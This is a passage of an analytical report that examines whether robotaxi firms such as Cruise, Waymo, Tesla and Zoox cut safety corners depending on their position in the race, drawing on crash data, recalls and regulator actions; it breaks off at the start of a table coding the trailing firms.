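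Cruise knew about these problems, which makes them more serious than a hazard nobody had imagined. But any careful developer keeps a list of known weaknesses, and some will remain when its cars go driverless. Showing that Cruise cut a corner would require evidence that its staff thought it should wait for a fix, or that rivals would have waited.

Cruise's reliance on remote staff is weaker evidence. The New York Times reported that remote staff had to assist a car every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Vogt replied that the cars received remote help only 2% to 4% of the time. Both claims could be true, since frequent requests for help take up little time if each one is short. If Cruise's cars needed more help than Waymo's, that would show weaker technology, but hiring people to help them is a precaution.

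Remote staff couldn't have prevented the dragging, because the car acted on its own and the sequence lasted less than nine seconds. But they might have helped Cruise understand it sooner. One remote worker had seen and heard the bumps, according to Cruise's interview notes, and another had seen the car pulling over. Cruise didn't interview them until more than a week later.

Cruise's pace of expansion is a more plausible example of a cut corner. Besides the two crashes that August, a San Francisco Fire Department memo blamed two stalled Cruise cars for delaying an ambulance carrying a man who died. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass. Within weeks, Cruise was again discussing a larger fleet with the DMV. But the evidence that its own staff thought it was growing too fast comes mainly from anonymous interviews, and includes no equivalent of the warning Robbie Miller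 sent Uber's executives five days before the Tempe crash.

Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had improved the cars' ability to detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. The day after the crash, Vogt and his chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

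Cruise had an argument for keeping its cars on the road, since it counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But the cars kept running without a driver for another three weeks, and Cruise had a software fix ready by November 2, so a pause would have interrupted service for about a month. Staff asked whether to ground the cars but didn't insist on it, which makes this a borderline case of cutting a corner.

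The reports to NHTSA are the clearest case, because federal rules required the missing information. Leaving it out also had an obvious benefit for a company that wanted to expand. On October 16, a DMV official hinted to Cruise that the agency wanted to finish dealing with the crash before considering the company's "ramp up plan". The desire to grow probably contributed to Cruise's lack of candor, but that desire didn't necessarily come from competition with Waymo. In their messages that night, Cruise's executives complained about the media and unnamed "enemies", and a company seeking $50 billion a year would have wanted to expand even without a rival.

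Ordinary technology-industry habits may also explain some of Cruise's behavior. Luu, an engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the industry and probably more open than what happens at most large technology companies. That would explain Cruise's behavior regardless of its place in the race. But Waymo came out of Google, so an explanation based on industry culture would also have to account for why Waymo was different.

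### Penalties and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behavior after it hit the woman and Cruise's failure to disclose that behavior. Cruise could still test in California with safety operators, but it paused driverless operations everywhere within days and recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems. Vogt resigned in November. In December, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and much of its senior leadership left.

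The fines were small by comparison.

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in an order signed on September 26, 2024. The order also required at least two years of regular reports, including the safety benchmarks Cruise would use to decide whether to expand or shrink its operations.
- The federal criminal case cost Cruise $500,000 and obliged it to set up a safety compliance program.
- The CPUC fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000.

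Together these come to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). The suspension mattered far more, because it stopped Cruise's driverless business in its main market while Waymo kept operating. So a robotaxi firm can lose heavily from its own mistakes even when fines are trivial, but only if regulators are willing to withdraw its permit.

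On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Waymo was moving into more cities at the time and Tesla was planning its own service. Cruise had gone from rough parity in San Francisco to far behind in about a year, and GM then quit, as the discouragement effect would predict. GM moved the technology into driver assistance for its own cars.

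## Waymo's caution and its safety record as leader

Waymo's reputation for caution rests on a handful of decisions to accept delays to reduce risk. It made most of them while it had a large lead and Alphabet's money, so they are weak evidence of how it behaves under pressure. Its record since late 2025 is a better test, because Waymo has been growing very fast, new rivals have appeared, and two of its safety fixes seem to have failed.

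### Decisions that cost Waymo time

Google gave up its copilot system after watching how its own staff used it. In the early 2010s it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, told them to keep watching the road, and filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that some employees had napped, put on makeup or played with their phones at freeway speed. Google concluded that people can't reliably supervise a system that works nearly all the time, and decided to build only cars that need no help from the people inside.

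This meant giving up a product that Google might have sold years before Waymo's first paid robotaxi ride at the end of 2018. Google could easily accept the loss because it had no close rival yet and made its money from other businesses. But Google had also looked at the videos, while Uber's managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras facing their operators. A company that doesn't look for a hazard can sincerely believe it is safe to continue, whether it is ahead or behind in the race.

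Waymo also kept safety operators for a long time. Google started work in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, 11 years later. Cruise took about eight years to reach the same point, and Levandowski wanted Uber to have cars running with nobody at the wheel within two years of setting up its unit. Waymo took longer partly because it was first, not only because it was cautious. The first company has to solve problems that later ones can partly avoid by hiring its engineers and buying better sensors. Money probably did more than the lead to let Waymo take that long, since a start-up with the same lead but no rich parent would have struggled to pay its staff for a decade with almost no revenue.

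The third decision was to expand slowly. Waymo took almost three years to go from public driverless service in Phoenix to paid driverless rides in San Francisco. It did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). According to Axios, part of the delay comes from Waymo's reliance on detailed maps, which some rivals consider unnecessary.

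Because Waymo expanded slowly, Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco 14 months before Waymo did. Those months are the best chance to tell whether Waymo's caution came from its lead or its money, because Waymo was behind Cruise on permits but still rich. There is no public evidence that it dropped a precaution to catch up, which mildly supports the view that money, or habit, kept it careful. The support is only mild because Waymo was still ahead nationally and probably had the better system, so its managers may never have felt behind. Regulators also controlled part of the timetable.

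### Levandowski's tests at Google

Google's project wasn't always careful, even when it had hardly any competition. Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker in 2018 that Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, had changed the cars' software in 2011 so he could take them on routes the project had ruled out. When a colleague, Isaac Taylor, objected, Levandowski took him for a ride to show him why the tests were needed. Their car boxed in another car trying to join the freeway. The other car spun into the median, and Levandowski swerved so hard to avoid it that he badly injured Taylor's spine. The two men didn't go back to check on the other driver, and Levandowski kept his job.

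Levandowski clearly cut a safety corner, because he got around a limit that his own project had set. He did it at the leading firm, when no rival was close enough to hurry him. The story took seven years to come out, so other firms that avoided a public disaster may have similar episodes in their past.

Levandowski later complained to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that the team was too averse to risk, which suggests that he was losing the argument inside Google by then. When he moved to Uber, he again pushed for speed, and engineers again objected. He behaved in much the same way at the leader and at a laggard, so some of the difference between the two firms may come from who was in charge. Position in the race also matters, because a firm that is years behind has more reason to hire someone like Levandowski and put him in charge of its program, as Uber did.

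### How Waymo's crash record compares with human driving

Waymo publishes a regular comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each type of crash, Waymo counts every one involving physical contact with one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

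| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row amounts to 3 crashes, compared with 58 predicted from the benchmark. Waymo does best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with a predicted 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with a predicted 65. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, presumably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

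The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These choices strongly affect the reported reduction in crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because the San Francisco benchmark is far higher.

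Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because, by federal estimates, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo made the comparison itself, using a method from its own researchers' peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can check the crash counts because they come from reports that NHTSA requires.

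IIHS, the insurers' research institute, did its own analysis of federal data from 2021 to 2024. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot. IIHS isn't entirely independent of Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But like Waymo's analysis, it found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the reduction was smaller and covered a broader class of crashes.

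The main criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for judging how its cars change the current level of safety. It adds that nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This reply works well for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but less well for judging how careful Waymo is, because a company could comfortably beat the average driver and still skip precautions that its engineers wanted.

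TechSpot gives other reasons to be cautious about the IIHS comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low-speed crashes tend to be less severe. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with no passengers, so there was often nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo's weighting by area accounts for some of the differences between streets, but Waymo can't use the mileage data to adjust for time of day.

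Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from old miles may be a poor guide to the current system. More importantly for the race models, the comparison covers only crashes. It leaves out incidents in which a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything, and such incidents make up most of Waymo's recent trouble.

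### School buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were breaking traffic laws near school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, then drove on. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one where a car started moving while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

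Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 that covered more than 3,000 vehicles, and said it had finished updating their software by mid-November. But the violations continued. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that the update was complete.

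The number of violations after the update doesn't necessarily mean the cars got worse. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the Bay Area in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with 171 million in all the years before, so even an unchanged rate would put a large share of the violations after the update. Schools were presumably also watching more closely by then. The timing suggests that the update didn't solve the problem, although NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion.

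NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### Closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, about six months after opening California's freeways to passengers, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide because its cars had been driving into construction zones. One car carried a couple through a construction zone in the San Francisco area with police following (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). A federal recall in June covered almost 4,000 cars. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, and quoted Waymo as saying it had "identified an area of improvement".

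Waymo started bringing freeway rides back in late July. The problem came back too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 5 | Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and Waymo released an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
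| November 9 | Three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones |
| November 11 | The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| November 17 | The order became public, and news outlets reported that Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets |
| November 19 | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones where people were working. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and it has set no timetable. Waymo said that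 the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to believe given that there were 11 in under six weeks.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its service on surface streets continues.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two November recalls appear to cover the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. Waymo had also issued a recall in May over cars that drove into floodwater.

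Waymo may have cut a safety corner on the freeways. It knew about the hazard by May, resumed carrying passengers there in late July with a fix that turned out not to work, and continued through the new incidents in October and early November. It kept its cars on freeways for about six weeks after the first of those incidents, compared with the three weeks that Cruise kept its driverless cars running after the dragging crash. An important difference is that nobody was hurt in the Waymo incidents, but construction workers on foot have little protection from a car in a closed lane.

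Waymo's return to freeways was a mistake if its engineers tested the summer fix properly and it passed, but a cut corner if managers overruled engineers who said the fix wasn't ready or who wanted to stop in October. Investigators and litigants made many of Uber's and Cruise's internal documents public, but no comparable documents are public for this episode. Waymo's procedures call for a formal decision that each software release is safe enough, so there should be records that would settle the question.

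### More miles, closer rivals or growth targets

The simplest explanation for Waymo's troubles is that its cars drive much more than they used to. They had covered about 7 million driverless miles by late 2023 and 271 million by June 2026. Even at a constant rate of mistakes, Waymo would have made many more of them, and more people would have noticed.

The crash data support this explanation. Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million driverless miles through December 2025. Subtracting those figures from the June 2026 edition gives a rate of roughly 0.6 for the first half of 2026 in the four cities that appear in both. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed rose slightly. There were 48 in the first 171 million miles and 31 in roughly the next 100 million, where the old rate would have produced 28, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of crashes with serious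 injuries appears not to have risen, though Waymo leaves out cases for which it is still waiting for a police report. The newest miles look about as safe as the old ones, which partly answers Reimer's objection.

But extra miles don't explain everything, because Waymo's cars were also driving in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that cars in the company's 15 cities keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) recounts a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency responders and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles its cars drive or how many school buses they meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the freeway and school bus failures became more or less common per encounter. Mileage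 also can't explain why Waymo returned to the freeways before its fix worked.

A second explanation is that Waymo became less careful as rivals caught up. Armstrong's model predicts this when everyone knows everyone's capability. The gap has narrowed recently. In early December 2026, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Tesla had overtaken Waymo in robotaxis registered in Texas. Waymo was still far ahead in driverless miles and had the largest fleet in the country.

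The timing fits this explanation badly. Reports of the school bus violations emerged by October 2025, and Waymo opened California's freeways to passengers the following month. Both came less than a year after GM stopped funding Cruise, previously Waymo's closest rival, and well before Tesla passed Waymo in Texas. In November 2026, when the gap was narrowest, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides even where it was still allowed to. Managers may have been reacting to competition they expected, but no memo or testimony shows this.

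The third explanation is that Waymo became less cautious because it wanted to grow, regardless of which competitors were behind it. To get from 4,488 cars in November 2026 to its reported goal of 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to add more than 1,100 a month. Judging by the two recalls, it added fewer than 140 a month over the previous year.

An investment round in February 2026 valued Waymo at $126 billion. Investors who pay that price presumably expect rapid growth, which may weaken the old argument that Alphabet's cash lets Waymo take its time. Waymo itself connected the November recalls with growth when its spokesperson called them standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments", though that is a routine corporate phrase and not an admission that the company hurried.

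The return to freeways in July fits the growth explanation better than the other two. A robotaxi company that wants to serve whole metropolitan areas needs freeways, since trips across Los Angeles or Phoenix are slow without them, and each month off them delays that expansion even if the company has no competitors. The 20,000-car plan is weaker evidence because reports of it appeared only after most of the trouble had started. It is also hard for outsiders to separate the influence of growth targets from that of rivals, since a company may set a high target because it expects competition.

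The November halt is some evidence against the growth explanation. California's order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, so Waymo gave up rides there that it could have kept selling. But it halted them only after a regulator had called the same cars an imminent hazard, and one serious crash on a Phoenix freeway that week could have hurt its business far more than losing the rides did.

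## Tesla, Zoox and other trailing firms

Uber and Cruise are well known because of their crashes, so they are a poor guide to how trailing firms usually behave. Suppose ten equally careful firms are in a race, one leading and nine following, and two of them have a scandal through bad luck. Both will be followers 80% of the time, because there are more followers. A fair test of the claim about laggards must include every trailing firm, even those that hurt nobody or closed before most people had heard of them.

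Tesla is especially useful for this test because it is behind Waymo but rich. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If firms hurry only when they are running out of money, Tesla has no reason to hurry.

### How far behind Tesla is

In the week ending October 18, 2026, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no employee on board, more than the 406,000 a week Waymo had averaged there in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that the race "was never a real contest". But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week across the country in the spring, seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week.

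On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this included miles with an employee on board. By the end of September, the robotaxis had driven only about 2 million miles without an employee, so they would have had to drive almost 900,000 more each week to reach 10 million without one. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but well above the best week Lambert reported.

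Tesla's fleet has grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, by a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites, compared with Waymo's 4,488. Tesla was far behind Waymo when it launched and is now much closer in fleet size, but it still has only a small fraction of Waymo's driverless experience.

### Monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. Each carried an employee, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could stop the car but couldn't steer it. This is weaker protection than a safety operator behind the wheel, which Waymo, Uber and Cruise used in testing.

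In an early crash in July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and failed to continue, so the monitor, who was not in the driver's seat, asked for help. A remote driver took control, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. A monitor in the driver's seat could presumably have driven the car away. Leaving that seat empty departed from rivals' practice and made the service look closer to driverless than it was, but there is no public evidence that Tesla's staff objected to it.

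Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, seven months after the launch, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. In March, Electrek (2026) counted about 35 cars in Austin that still had monitors and one without, which stayed in a small part of the city. Tesla started rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it has no permit for driverless rides, it was still using safety drivers in July.

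Seven months is short compared with Waymo's 11 years, but Tesla started with far better technology than Google had in 2009 and had data from its customers' cars. Its Austin fleet had covered an estimated 800,000 miles with monitors by early 2026, far more than the 50,000 California now requires. By that standard Tesla didn't rush, although testing with a monitor in the passenger seat is less careful than testing with an operator at the wheel.

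### Tesla's defense of its pace

The best evidence that Tesla has been cautious is that it missed its own expansion targets. In mid-2025 Musk predicted the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. In January 2026 the company told investors it would enter seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, but it had started in only three of them by July 20, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. On a July 22 earnings call, Musk said Tesla wanted to grow as fast as it could "without harm to anyone". Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said it wanted to sort out problems in a small fleet before expanding.

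Missing these targets was costly for Tesla, whose shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings, largely because investors believed in its robotaxis and humanoid robots. So the delay may well reflect restraint. But the cars may also not have been good enough for Tesla to move any faster, in which case it gave up little by waiting.

Tesla began expanding faster soon afterwards. In July, after several analysts had written about the slow expansion, it announced launches in Tampa and Orlando. On the earnings call the next day, an analyst asked why Tesla still had dozens of cars and not hundreds. Four months later it had more than 1,300. The timing suggests pressure from investors, but no public internal document confirms it. Musk would also have a personal reason to want growth even if Tesla were ahead of Waymo, since his $1 trillion pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis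 in operation.

### Cameras without radar or lidar

Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone and stopped fitting radar to its most popular cars in 2021. Two years later, the Washington Post reported that the decision had alarmed some Tesla engineers, who had looked for ways to talk Musk out of it. Musk has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

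The engineers' objections came four years before the Austin launch and were about customers' cars, which had a human driver to catch mistakes. Similar objections to Tesla's robotaxi plans would be stronger evidence that it cut a corner, but none are public. In Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Fred Lambert suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped in several low-speed crashes with small or unusual objects.

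### Tesla's crashes per mile

Early estimates suggested that Tesla's robotaxis crashed much more often than human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis that found 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says its own customers average one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so its robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. Fortune (2026) instead used an NHTSA estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles and estimated that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often.

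These comparisons are unfair to Tesla, because the federal reports include scrapes that a human driver would never report and crashes that other people caused. Tesla later released its descriptions of 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor on board. The crashes fall roughly into the following groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla, which was stationary in six cases | 8 |
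| The Tesla hit a stationary object or a parked vehicle while driving itself | 5 |
| A remote driver hit a fence or a barricade | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car, or the car hit a curb after a puncture | 2 |

The seven crashes in the second and third rows all happened by the end of January. Counting only those, there was about one crash every 114,000 miles. That is still twice the rate Tesla gives for its customers, but one of the seven was a tire touching a curb at 2 mph. On the other hand, the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have crashed more often.

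The record without monitors is more relevant to whether Tesla removed them too early. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles. Crashes per mile seem to have fallen. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without monitors by its July earnings call and drove about 1.6 million more by the end of September. Crashes rose more slowly, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, though Motorhead treats that rise as a sign that the cars are getting less safe.

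Motorhead mentions one injury among these driverless crashes. It appears to be the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Over 2 million miles, there would be about 1.3 injury crashes at Waymo's rate and about 7.5 at the human benchmark rate that Waymo uses. So Tesla's driverless cars may well injure fewer people than human drivers do, but one case is too few to show whether they are better or worse than Waymo's. The comparison also favors Tesla somewhat, because its cars have often kept to quieter neighborhoods outside city centers, while the benchmark comes from places where Waymo drives.

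Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, crashed eight times in about its first two months of service, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

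In July, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's driverless fleet had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Since Tesla's driverless cars had been in about three crashes a month, this is true only if minor crashes don't count as notable.

Tesla's use of remote drivers is a more distinctive weakness. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver had control of a Tesla, usually because the car had got stuck. It found none in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the car but don't drive it. This suggests that Tesla's software needs more human help, and steering a car remotely adds risks.

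### What Tesla kept from the public

For most of a year, Tesla was the only company that blacked out every description in its crash reports for automated driving systems. Federal rules allow this for confidential business information, and NHTSA could still read the full text. Tesla's conduct was therefore much less serious than that of Cruise, which omitted the dragging from what it told the agency.

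Tesla's reason for the redactions matters more for race models than the redactions do. According to Electrek, the company argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress, and that publishing them would hurt it financially. This is unusually direct evidence of a robotaxi firm withholding safety information because it was in a race. The secrecy seems to have helped Tesla little, since the descriptions showed that other people had caused many of the crashes.

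Redactions also obscure crashes involving customers' cars. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported that its driver-assistance software was on. Human drivers were responsible for those cars, so the crashes don't belong in the robotaxi record.

Testimony from inside Tesla is scarce. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent NHTSA a letter that criticizes Tesla's safety statistics and cites former workers who labeled video from customers' cars. They described the software nearly hitting children and failing to avoid a construction zone, and one said they wouldn't ride in a Tesla robotaxi even if paid. These accounts are evidence that the technology was weak, not that Tesla dropped a precaution.

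NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate a petition's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, and the evidence submitted with the petition was three video links. The agency has also opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab.

### Zoox and cars without manual controls

Zoox is also a laggard with a rich owner. Amazon bought it in 2020 for $1.2 billion, and it opened a driverless service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, about five years after Waymo's in Phoenix. Its rides were free for almost a year. Federal rules were partly responsible for the slow start. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and federal safety standards were written for cars that have them, so Zoox couldn't charge passengers until NHTSA granted it an exemption.

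In 2022 Zoox certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards instead of asking for an exemption, and NHTSA began investigating whether the vehicle did. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation and allowed demonstration rides, and Zoox agreed to stop claiming that its vehicles complied.

NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption for paid rides in July 2026. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 as the total for both years. Roy's figure fits federal law, which caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Zoox must send NHTSA extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop where they shouldn't, and the agency can change the conditions depending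 on how the vehicles perform.

Tesla is now trying the route that Zoox gave up, having certified the Cybercab itself and begun commercial service with it in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply. NHTSA made 21 requests and, after a 30-day extension, gave Tesla until October 30 to answer, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results.

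If NHTSA finds the certification invalid, Tesla will have saved time by skipping a required step, which would be a fairly clear case of cutting corners. For now the law is unsettled, and some of the standards may matter little in a car that nobody drives. Zoox also read the rules this way in its own attempt in 2022.

Zoox's recalls are better evidence of how cautious it is. In March 2025 it recalled 258 vehicles that could brake hard without warning, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its test cars. In April an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox paused its driverless operations, changed the software and then recalled 270 vehicles. In December it recalled another 332 because they sometimes crossed the center line near intersections.

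The recalls show that Zoox's software had faults. Zoox showed more restraint by pausing in April than Cruise did after the dragging crash, but it also had much less to lose, because it had no paying passengers and had not yet opened to the public.

### Firms that quit, paused or delayed

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with more than $3 billion, closed in October 2022. Ford said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. This fits the discouragement effect only loosely, because in the models a firm gives up when a rival is too far ahead, whereas Ford's reason would also apply to the leader. GM's exit from robotaxis fits better, because the company cited competition. Five months before it closed, Argo had removed the safety operators from some cars in Miami and Austin, but those cars carried only its employees.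 Too little is public to tell whether Argo removed the operators too early.

In May 2024, Motional paused its commercial rides, cut about 550 jobs and postponed its driverless service to 2026, a date it then kept to. It said it would focus on its core technology instead of near-term business. Aptiv, a car parts company and one of Motional's two owners, had decided to stop funding it, and Hyundai, the other owner, then committed close to $1 billion.

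A shortage of money explains Motional's pause better than the discouragement that leads a laggard to spend less. Waymo's lead was much bigger in 2026 than in 2024, so if the gap had caused the pause, Motional shouldn't have come back. Motional responded to the shortage by delaying driverless rides, though it could have launched early to impress investors.

Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, put trucks ahead of robotaxis. In October 2024 it postponed its first driverless truck runs from the end of that year to April 2025, saying it needed more time to validate the system. It started the runs between Dallas and Houston roughly on the new schedule. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, though Aurora said this wasn't necessary for safety.

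Aurora's choice of trucks is consistent with discouragement in the robotaxi race, but Aurora is a poor test of how laggards treat safety. Waymo had shelved its own trucking program in 2023, so Aurora was arguably the leader in self-driving trucks by the time of the delay.

Avride, a smaller company, stayed in the race and kept human monitors in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after finding 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a monitor present, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow down for stopped ones. Avride said that such incidents were becoming less frequent relative to its mileage, and in August it recalled 223 vehicles. Its software was evidently poor, but there is no sign that it removed monitors early.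 There is no public information on whether it trained and supervised them well enough.

### Coding the trailing firms

The table includes Uber, Cruise and Apple for comparison. It measures each firm's gap by how long after Waymo, which started in 2020, the firm opened a driverless service to the public. Confidence in the coding is high if an official investigation or internal documents support it, medium if outsiders can check much of it in federal records, and low if it depends mainly on company statements or news reports.

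| Firm | Gap to Waymo | Money available | Precaution dropped or kept | Main source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Never opened a driverless service | Large budget, but the chief executive considered closing the unit | Dropped: second operator | NTSB | High |
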